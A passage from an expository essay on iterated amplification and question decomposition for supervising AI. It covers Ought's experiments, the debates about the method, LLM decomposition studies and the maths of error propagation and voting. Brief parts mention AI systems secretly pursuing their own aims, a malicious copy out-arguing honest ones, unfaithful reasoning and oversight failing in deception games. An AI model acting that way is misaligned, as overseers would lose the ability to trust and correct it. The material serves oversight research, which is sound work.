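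The results depend heavily on the settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data. For the two-level arguments, the best rule was to take nearly the lowest probability that anyone gave to a step and reject the claim if it was below 23%. Each argument received about 32 judgments on average, so a single sceptical judge could veto it. A more ordinary rule, which used the median judgment and a 75% threshold, got only 55% of the verdicts right, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they tended to believe what they were shown.

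The experiment also did not show that a second level of splitting helps. The difference between 65% and 69% is tiny for a sample this small, and some of the judges on the two-level arguments saw slightly more text. This lack of evidence matters more for amplification than the overall accuracy does, because the method depends on each added level bringing further gains.

### Where the pieces fell short

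Ought went through the mistakes one by one, using a middling rule under which nine false claims passed. In eight of the nine, judges had failed to notice that some part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and Ebert meant immature people in their twenties. Write S for the claim, q for a quotation and t for the full review. Ought found many false claims for which

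P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who saw only the quotation was right to find the claim plausible. Remarks scattered across the review, including a mention that one activist was a college graduate, made clear that the activists were older, but the second expert had only 200 characters to rebut the claim.

In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The smaller claims were that he stressed its politics and that he was excited to see it spread. These seem to support the larger claim but don't establish it, because he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no sentence in it described the gap.

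Under the same rule, the judges also rejected twelve true claims. A related problem in six of them was that the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small argument. For example, one review describes a woman who puts up with a racist patient, a pickup truck belching smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, although no single sentence does. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments also contributed to eight of the twelve failures.

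Some of this looks fixable. Ought proposed letting the second expert explain an objection in words, and using larger trees made of simpler steps, but had not tried either. It also warned that its own staff had written both the claims and the arguments, and had picked claims that suited a two-level argument. In every case, someone who had read the whole review decided how to split the question. The results are therefore evidence about whether strangers can judge the pieces, but not about whether anyone could have found the right pieces without reading the review.

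### Why Ought stopped experimenting on people

Wei Dai, a longtime commentator on AI alignment, later asked in a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) whether this was the last update. The results did not seem very conclusive to him, and Ought had talked of doing more.

Ought's explanation in a public question-and-answer session in August 2022 partly answers him. Ought said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right way to split it. It had considered essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether splitting did not work or they should have picked a simpler task. Their findings also seemed unlikely to carry over to real use.

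By then Ought had begun adding features based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to its product Elicit, as jungofthewon announced in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*. Elicit became an assistant for people reviewing scientific literature, which gave Ought real tasks to split and users who would notice bad answers. Stuhlmüller saw Elicit as a natural continuation of the work with volunteers, now that language models could do some of the volunteers' jobs.

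Ought found that small experiments were a poor way to tell whether people can solve hard questions by splitting them, so its work doesn't show that they can't. That result is disappointing for a method that depends on the answer, and it left the theoretical objections about as strong as before.

### Understanding that nobody in the tree has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised one such objection in 2018. He pictured workers who each last one day, starting with only concrete arithmetic but clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He picked this example because he could think of no everyday metaphor for it that would be good enough for engineering. An ordinary second derivative can be explained to a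 beginner as acceleration, but he doubted that Hessian-free optimisation could be explained in a similar way, or that people who did not know calculus would invent the metaphor.

He did see one way the workers might succeed. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room produces sensible answers in Chinese. Workers who follow such rules could in principle carry out any computation, including one that invents Hessian-free optimisation. But then none of them would understand what the system was calculating, so even well-intentioned workers couldn't object when it calculated something harmful.

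This is a serious problem for amplification, which is supposed to be both capable and safe. Workers who must understand what they are doing may never reach the difficult ideas, but if they don't need to understand it, Yudkowsky sees no reason why the whole system would share their values.

Christiano agreed that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system. He argued that a system becomes dangerous when something inside it optimises for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that do not do this, and to combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation. He accepted that the original problem would remain if the workers ended up running a harmful optimiser they did not understand. He also accepted that amplification could not do better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he thought that people would eventually arrive at good enough answers,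 even with only a short time each.

Christiano thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to how far people can decompose thinking, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results. Ought's experiments were too small to provide that test. An argument of four or five steps about a film review cannot contain much understanding that its participants lack. The 41-person relay comes a little closer, since its players were adding to a program that none of them had time to understand. It stalled because of one wrong line, which is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about capability but doesn't bear on safety.

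### Finding the right split

Wentworth's 2022 objection is more practical. He called it a rant and said his considered views were kinder. In his experience, people who have worked at a company with more than a dozen employees do not expect people to be good at dividing up intellectual work. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent and trying to help, but bureaucracies are still bad at their jobs. He blames a shortage of people who can coordinate others and decide how to divide work between them. In amplification, the expert needs this skill before any of the copies can be useful.

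Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows what the law allows. He would expect a better contract from a business owner who is also an expert in contract law, because when two people split the work, the owner doesn't know which facts the lawyer needs and the lawyer doesn't know what to ask.

An engineer who agreed with him described the same thing from his last job. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away once someone realised the customer wanted something slightly different. He thought ten people could design a better device than one if they talked constantly and all understood most of the project, but that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would make no progress.

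Wentworth accepts that some work splits well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he objects that amplification needs people to be able to split nearly every problem, and then every subproblem too. A single subproblem that people cannot split blocks every problem that depends on it.

In 2019, before Ought's experiments were finished, Wentworth had told Christiano his doubts and asked what the plan was if the experiments failed. By Wentworth's account, Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research, and three years later he mostly had. The 2018 paper contains a fuller answer, that a split can be very inefficient as long as it helps at all. This answer covers slow teams, but a split that leaves out the decisive consideration, like the fact about the business that the lawyer never thought to ask for, may not help at all.

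Shah, one of those who defended the idea against Wentworth, pointed out that all the copies share one model, so developers could put enormous effort into one good procedure for working together and every copy would have it, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if so much depended on it, somebody ought to test it on people. Shah also argued that if each agent may ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. This didn't persuade Wentworth, who replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any scheme by saying it might start working at some unimaginable size.

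Wei Dai was sceptical of amplification himself, but he thought Wentworth was too confident. He argued that economists mostly trace the inefficiency of organisations to people wanting different things, and copies of one person would want the same things. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people where nearly everyone had the same goals, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter supported him with the example of his shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating who could do what, until they put a price on each small risk of infection and most of the arguing stopped. They had argued because they didn't know how much each activity was worth to the others, not because anyone was selfish.

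The house is good evidence that honest people with shared aims can still coordinate badly. It also gives Shah's view some support, because one well-chosen rule fixed most of the problem, and a team of copies could all adopt such a rule at once. The relay is more relevant to this dispute than the film reviews, since its players had to find their own splits. They mostly failed, but they were beginners with no agreed procedure. Some began to invent one, labelling their notes so that later players would know what to skip.

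### One question that splits and one that resists

Some questions split almost perfectly. Ought's example is whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. This splits into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The question about the participants splits into whether there was a placebo and whether participants knew if they had received it. The question of whether there was a placebo splits into asking, for each paragraph of the paper, whether it mentions one.

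Anyone who can read can answer that last question in a minute, without knowing what the trial was about. The answers are short, and combining them takes little judgement. This arrangement also avoids the most common mistake of Ought's judges, who overlooked missing evidence because they saw only the quotations someone had chosen for them. Here someone reads every paragraph, so if none of them mentions a placebo, the team knows the paper doesn't report one.

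Yudkowsky's example is hard to split this way. Suppose a person needs a hundred days of study to learn enough mathematics to invent Hessian-free optimisation, and each worker has one day. If a hundred workers each study a different day's worth of the material, each ends up knowing one percent of it. Having them work in sequence is not much better, because the worker on day sixty has to absorb fifty-nine days of notes and still make progress within a single day. Someone who studies for a hundred days also breaks the subject into pieces, but she keeps what she has learned, and what she learns on day sixty depends on it.

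Amplification has an answer to this that no experiment with volunteers could test. A copy of the learner in a late round of training has already trained on the answers from all the earlier rounds, so the hundred days of study could take place in the learner instead of in any one worker. However, the tree still has to produce the right material to train on, and the expert who combines the answers is still a person who has only one day.

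Stuhlmüller later wished he had been clearer about this difficulty when he presented the idea. His examples were fairly concrete, such as estimating a quantity by breaking it into factors. For problems far beyond what the overseer could tackle alone, he wrote, the person splitting the problem is specifying general methods for learning new concepts and reasoning with them, which seems harder to get right.

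## Splitting questions with language models

A language model can do all the jobs that Ought gave to its volunteers. It can split a question, answer the pieces and combine the answers, and it can do so thousands of times. Researchers can also limit each fresh copy of the model to the text they give it, whereas a volunteer who has read a whole film review cannot forget it.

A language model can often guess the answer before it splits the question, so it may write sensible subquestions, answer them, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. It can also easily stop splitting too early. Splitting a question can improve the current answer without changing the model, whereas iterated amplification also trains the model on the combined answers.

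### Summaries of whole books

In an early attempt, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels, with people still judging the work but only in small pieces. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. OpenAI had already used human feedback to improve summaries of short posts and articles. Doing the same with novels would have required each rater to read the whole book first, making each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

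A simple program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries of about ten neighbouring chunks for the model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. The model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, as context for the story so far.

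People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce summaries people preferred. Choosing between two summaries took about a third as long as writing one. Once the model had about 10,000 examples to imitate, an additional comparison also improved it more than an additional example did. This gives developers a practical reason to train a model with rewards rather than by imitation.

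Raters scored each summary separately, and the model got no credit when a summary improved the ones above it. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the bottom level consisted of the model's own summaries. If the model invented a wedding in a lower summary, a higher summary that reported the wedding would still deserve a good rating.

Judging the results did require people who had read the books. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen, and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to just over 15%. Summaries written by people scored much better on average. The model's whole-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level carry over into the final summary.

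Many of the summaries read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. The program that cut up the books had no way to ask questions. A better way of splitting would fix this mistake by letting the model ask what was going on, and a copy that had read the rest of the chapter could answer in a sentence.

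It is less clear what would help when love or resentment builds up through details that are each too small for a chapter summary, because nobody would know to ask about them. Ought's judges had the same trouble with a film review whose praise was spread over a whole paragraph.

Training on the upper levels was also disappointing. A model trained only on the opening section of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues made ad hoc choices about what to train on and when, so better choices might have helped. But they did not find the gains from the upper levels that amplification relies on.

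The splitting produced training data, because people could rate summaries of text they had no time to read. But the researchers skipped distillation, so no model learned to summarise a book in one pass. Distillation would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation, since most of the work was summarising the original chunks.

### Giving each subquestion its own context

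Models usually do better on hard questions if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. A person could supervise a model by reading this reasoning, provided it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting questions makes the reasoning more faithful. They used a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

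One of their examples is the question of whether The Shins formed before Paramore. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in free prose. It can also write subquestions and answer them one after another in a single text, while still seeing the original question. In the version with separate contexts, one copy of the model sees only "When was the band The Shins formed?" and answers 1996, and another copy answers 2004 for Paramore. The model then receives the original question along with both answers. When one subquestion depends on another, the model fills in the earlier answer before asking the later subquestion.

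The researchers tried all three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections:

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a mistake was inserted in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means the answer depended on more of it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
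| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every worked example had the answer "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The model answered 79.7% of questions correctly when it saw some worked examples but wrote out no reasoning. Using separate contexts therefore kept about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought.

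The clearest evidence for isolation comes from tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Writing subquestions in a single context did not protect the model from the suggestion, and it did worse than with an ordinary chain of thought. Hiding the suggestion from the copies that answered the subquestions did help. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when some of it reaches the answer directly. A copy that sees only a question about The Shins cannot be swayed by the user's guess unless the subquestion repeats it. The copy that combines the answers does see the guess, so the guess can still influence the final answer directly, which would explain why accuracy still fell by nine points.

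Isolation also has drawbacks. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense by themselves, got no useful answer, and asked them again without fixing them. When an answer depends on its steps, checking those steps is more useful, but a mistake in one is more likely to make the answer wrong. A third of the answers changed after the researchers inserted a mistake.

Since 2023, many models have been trained to reason at length before they answer. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 paper on these models, cites a comparison in which they were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the comparison tested only one kind of misleading hint on one benchmark. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in leading models of both kinds without planting any hints. It used pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south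 of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. A model that answers no to one should answer yes to the other.

The gap between the three methods may therefore be quite different in current models, but the reason isolation helps does not depend on the model. Isolation may even improve accuracy in some cases. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models on the same problems alone, paired with a second problem, and late in a long conversation. It found that the extra material made them reason for less time.

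### Recursive language models

Models also tend to get worse as their input gets longer, even when all of it fits in the context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) works around this by storing the long text in a programming environment instead of the model's input. The model receives the text's length and its opening, then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut them up and send them to other copies of itself or to a cheaper model. Their answers stay in the environment, and the model receives only a short extract of anything its code prints. When the model stores a final answer, the program returns it.

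Because the model writes code, it can use a loop to send every line of a document to a separate copy. A model that had to write out each request by hand could delegate only a few. The copies can also split their own pieces further, up to a limit set in advance. These are the scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the subquestions:

| | Questions about a body of code | Research across 1,000 documents | Classifying and counting entries | Finding matching pairs of entries |
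|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text stored outside, no subquestions | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of subquestions | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the model, and splitting added little. In the document task, the text was far too long for GPT-5 to read. Splitting made a real difference on the last two tasks, where nearly every line matters and has to be read. Finding matching pairs is also a rare case in which each further level clearly helped. Ought could not show this with its film reviews.

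Adding levels of subquestions did not always help. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the score for counting entries fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. Qwen3-Coder made more programming errors than GPT-5, and with a second level, the copies answering its subquestions could make them too.

The researchers also tried a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, and the recursive version solved 50.6%, although recursion lowered the score on the mathematics problems from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. This supports part of Wentworth's complaint about amplification, that finding the right split is a separate skill and a bad split can be worse than none. It also supports Shah's reply, because one set of instructions from a person improved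 every copy at once.

Nearly all of this work improves answers only at the time of use. Zhang and colleagues also ran two small training experiments. In one, they trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 selected records of a much larger model splitting problems this way. Its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to the training examples. In the other, they used reinforcement learning with checkable answers to train an even smaller model to find and reproduce passages in texts of 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to texts of a million tokens.

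Both small models learned to split questions and delegate the parts, and they still have to do this for every question. In the 2018 algorithm, H' did this rather than the learner. Christiano and colleagues expected H' to need relatively little data. The first experiment's use of a thousand examples is consistent with that expectation, though the expert there was a larger model rather than a person.

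*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies how to train such models. There, the running copy of the model sees only its own subproblem and returns only the answer. This resembles amplification, where the expert sees the learner's answers but not how it reached them.

### Choosing between several attempts

A problem can also be split into finding an answer and recognising a correct one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on bugs from real software projects, using hidden tests to check each fix. The model solved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks. Other model calls then criticised the attempts and compared them in pairs, without seeing the hidden tests, and picked a correct one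 on 76.4% of tasks.

The researchers also work out when this should succeed. Suppose the model makes k attempts at a step, and each is good with probability at least α. A critic rejects a bad attempt with probability at least β, and m critics look at each one. Each pair of attempts then gets r votes, and each vote favours a good attempt over a bad one with probability at least ½ + σ. If the attempts, criticisms and votes are independent, then

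chance of failure ≤ (1 − α)ᵏ + k²(1 − β)ᵐ · exp(−2rσ²)

The first term is the chance that no attempt is good. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a bad attempt beats a good one. Making more attempts shrinks the first term but doesn't make a good attempt easier to recognise. If σ is above zero, even slightly, enough votes will make the second term arbitrarily small.

The number of votes needed can be large, however. In one test with another model, the measured edge σ was 0.04, and it rose to 0.09 when the comparisons could draw on more information about the software project. By the formula, pushing the voting factor below 1% takes, in the worst case, about 1,440 votes per pair with the smaller edge and 285 with the larger. With the extra information, the selection recovered 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%.

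The formula also requires a positive edge for every pair, not just on average. If the model reliably prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, more votes only make that choice more certain. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that a misleading comparison can produce a worse result than no selection at all.

This lets researchers measure whether a team of copies does better than one copy, which is amplification's main assumption. Here the team did better because the model could recognise good answers more reliably than it could produce them. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the method improved only the answers it was working on. A model trained on the selected answers would also learn any mistakes that the comparisons consistently favour.

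### Dividing the supervision among specialists

Some questions are hard because they cross several fields, and they may not split into simpler questions. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, instead divide the supervision among experts in different fields. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it is not heart disease. The researchers show how to measure a model's accuracy from many such judgements, each of which rules out one answer.

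Take a question with K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. The program picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is theirs. Usually they say no. Let q be how often the model avoids an answer that a specialist has ruled out. A correct model answer always avoids it, and a wrong one matches it one time in K − 1. The model's accuracy A is therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

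With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time answers correctly about 70% of the time. Each judgement gives less information than a correct answer would, so at that accuracy the estimate needs nearly four times as many judgements as correct answers to be equally precise.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better ways of arranging model calls into an agent, and the resulting agents performed better. The method therefore supplies a signal for improving a system, though the model does not learn from amplified answers. This signal comes from people outside the system, which amplification lacks. But the method needs a list of options in which exactly one is right and each has its own specialist, so it can suit a diagnosis but not a plan for a transit system.

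### Training with and without an outside check

Developers train many reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces those that pass. The model may split the problem along the way, but success is still defined by the check, much as it was defined by the result of the game for AlphaZero. Iterated amplification has no such check on the team's answers.

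*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that language models could plausibly improve by repeatedly thinking for longer and then learning to give the result directly, though developers are not known to do this. It also notes that AlphaGo Zero stopped improving after 40 days of training, when its network could no longer get better at predicting the results of its own search. A language model might also stop improving, and on questions without a checkable answer it would be hard to tell whether it had stopped at a good level.

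One company, Deep Cogito, says it trains models this way. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The company gives a model more computation to find a better answer, trains it to produce that answer directly, and repeats. It says the method is not limited to subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the approach to a model with 671 billion parameters, which received feedback on its reasoning as well as its final answers. Its reasoning was 60% shorter than that of a comparable DeepSeek model. The company's eight models cost less than $3.5 million in total.

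This case is the closest to a real product, but it differs from the 2018 proposal. For amplification, the company lists writing out reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. No person decides how to split questions, so the loop does not add a person's judgement to the training data in the way Christiano and colleagues intended. In its announcements, the company mostly compares its models with other companies' models. A comparison with the same models trained without the loop would better show how much the loop contributed.

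Distillation, one half of the method, is widespread in training leading models at larger laboratories, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Often a large model teaches a smaller one, as with Google's Gemma 3, though some developers also have a model learn from itself. A larger teacher provides better answers, but the largest model has no larger teacher, so this doesn't help anyone supervise it.

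Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), comes closer to the original aim. It proposes breaking any question that is too hard to supervise into smaller questions that people can probably supervise, then training on the resulting judgement. The plan describes the claim that people can supervise these smaller questions as a hypothesis. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the proposals that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using this kind of oversight in production.

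There is no public record of anyone running the full scheme at scale, with questions split based on how a person would split them and the combined answers used as training targets. Laboratories keep much of their training secret, though, so some may already train on amplified answers.

### Research questions that stay fuzzy after splitting

AI companies want AI systems to do much of the research on making later systems safe. This already works quite well when a benchmark can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

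Much safety research has no such benchmark. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and they worry most about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is estimating the probability that a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. An overconfident estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

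Splitting such a question may produce subquestions that are also fuzzy. For instance, researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave and study it, but experts disagree about how much these experiments reveal about quite different systems. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute list iterated amplification among the methods that assume one person can judge each piece correctly. They accept that splitting is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often that is true for this kind of research.

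They also doubt that existing methods can combine the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has even odds of being safe, and that ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe than if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would make the odds 2 to 1. The combined answer could therefore be badly wrong even if every subanswer is correct.

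Isolation makes this harder to notice. A copy that sees only one paper is protected from any bias in the rest of the discussion, but it cannot see that nine other papers make the same assumption. The person combining the answers would have to notice the shared assumption, perhaps across hundreds of papers. A model could make this easier by picking the few papers that matter, but the person would then have to trust its choice.

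Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new ways of combining evidence using questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else. Non-specialists would try to answer these with AI help, and their answers would be checked against the specialist's judgement.

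## How errors and attacks pass through the tree of subquestions

A few wrong subanswers can spoil a large tree. Suppose a question splits into five, each of those into five more, and each of those into five again. That makes 125 questions at the bottom, called leaves. If copies of the learner get each leaf wrong 1% of the time, independently of one another, and the final answer depends on every leaf, the chance that all the leaves are right is

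0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 0.28

Somebody also has to combine the answers at each of the 31 questions higher up. If combining them also fails 1% of the time, the chance that there are no errors anywhere in the tree falls to 0.21.

Some trees tolerate small errors. A transit planner who is slightly wrong about the cost of one bridge will probably still choose the right design. But in Ought's example of searching a medical paper for any mention of a placebo, a single mistaken "yes" makes the team report one. If a paper has a hundred paragraphs, none of which mentions a placebo, and the reader of each paragraph independently has a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes", the team will report a placebo about 63% of the time.

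Mistakes can build up in the same way from one round of training to the next. If the expert needs five subanswers and any bad one ruins the result, each round multiplies a small failure rate by about five. If the learner copied the team's failures as often as they occurred, an initial failure rate of one question in a million would grow to about a third of questions after eight rounds and 86% after nine. Christiano described this danger in 2016, two years before the first experiments.

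The experiments by Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem. The team's accuracy at squaring and cubing permutations, which the expert can do alone, quickly approached 100%, so the higher levels could build on reliable subanswers. They would lack that reliable base in a task where even the simplest questions have slightly uncertain answers.

### Asking three copies instead of one

Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts by installing spares. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated what happens when three identical circuits do the same job and a fourth passes on the majority's answer. If each circuit fails with probability p, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail, which has probability

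3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three independent answers are wrong is 0.03%. Taking the majority of three answers at each leaf therefore raises the chance of getting all 125 leaves right from 0.28 to 0.96, but it requires 375 answers instead of 125.

The calculation assumes that the vote never goes wrong and that the three failures are independent. Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. Laas, in *Fault Tolerant Computing*, distinguishes faults that occur while a machine is running, which are usually random, from design defects, which cause the same errors every time. The computing magazine cs4fn gives the example of the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed less than 40 seconds after launch. The backup computer ran the same program as the main one, so it failed in the same way.

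Even a modest share of common errors undoes much of the gain. Suppose each copy is still wrong about 1% of the time, but some of those errors are on leaves that every copy gets wrong:

| Share of errors common to all three copies | Chance that all 125 leaves are right after voting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| One tenth | 0.86 |
| Half | 0.53 |
| All | 0.28 |

Developers can try to make the copies' errors less alike. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* notes that repeated samples from one model differ only through the randomness of sampling, which may not be enough. It suggests rewording the question, reordering the material or adding something irrelevant to see whether the answer changes. It also suggests using a different model as a judge.

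That should catch mistakes that depend on wording, but not a false belief that every copy holds. If the whole field of linguistics is wrong about some concept, for example, every translator who relies on it will make the same mistake, however many times anyone asks. A bad translation might reveal that something went wrong, but finding which step in a large tree caused the error is harder.

### Reliability amplification

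Majority voting also needs answers that can match, as when two circuits both output a 0. Two good plans for a transit system may have nothing in common. For this more general case, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that fails less often than any one of them.

In the simplest version, three copies discuss the problem and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad, which Christiano takes to mean actively working against the others. Two or more are bad with a probability of about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore at first. Exactly one is bad with a probability of about 3ε. If the group then adopts the bad proposal with probability r, its total failure rate is roughly

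3εr + 3ε²

Choosing at random among the three proposals makes r one third, so the group fails slightly more often than a single copy. The group does better only if the good copies can recognise good proposals. If they are fooled only one time in ten, a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.3%. In the tree of 125 leaves, this would raise the chance of success from 0.28 to 0.67, still well below the 0.96 from ideal majority voting.

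Christiano acknowledged that voting among copies works only under certain conditions. The copies must be able to recognise good answers that differ from their own. If they can't, and each picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%. The copies must also be about equally capable, since one very capable malicious copy could out-argue two honest but less capable ones. Arguing and voting take time away from working on the problem.

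Long tasks add a further difficulty because three copies may each have a different plan. Choosing one copy's first move commits the group to a plan that only that copy understands, and if it fails later, the other two cannot take over. Christiano thought the copies would need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

The scheme therefore gives up some ability to gain reliability, while splitting questions does the reverse. Suppose one round of voting cuts the failure rate by a factor R and costs an amount Δ of ability, and one round of splitting raises the failure rate by a factor R′ and adds Δ′ of ability. Undoing the damage from one round of splitting takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, so the system makes progress overall only if

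Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If each round of splitting makes failures five times as common and each round of voting cuts them to a third, it takes about one and a half rounds of voting to offset one round of splitting. Christiano considered the condition quite plausible but far from certain, and he did not measure either effect.

A later analysis, described in a summary published by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, examines a related set-up in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps narrow the gap between each overseer and the system it oversees, but with too many, the failures multiply. For a gap of 400 Elo points between the weakest and strongest systems, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, the estimated success rate of oversight is 51.7% in a debating game and 13.5% in Mafia, a game about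 spotting liars. These results are weak evidence about amplification in particular, but they are a good reason not to assume that more levels are always better.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Training may itself remove some errors, as Christiano expected for learners trained with rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward for any action shifts by at most 0.01, so the learner should still avoid very bad actions. He thought a learner trained by imitation would need explicit reliability amplification, since it might copy the overseer's failures.

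Richard Möhn, an independent researcher whom Christiano funded, set out to test this. Möhn's *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan to convert the program behind the 2018 experiments from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail some of the time, and see whether the overall failure rate goes up or down. William Saunders provided his own version of the program, and he and Möhn got it running again.

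Möhn began with the original supervised method. He trained a very small network on easy tasks, added mistakes to the overseer's answers, and compared how the network learned at different failure rates. The network became more reliable than the amplified team training it, which is the opposite of the 2018 result.

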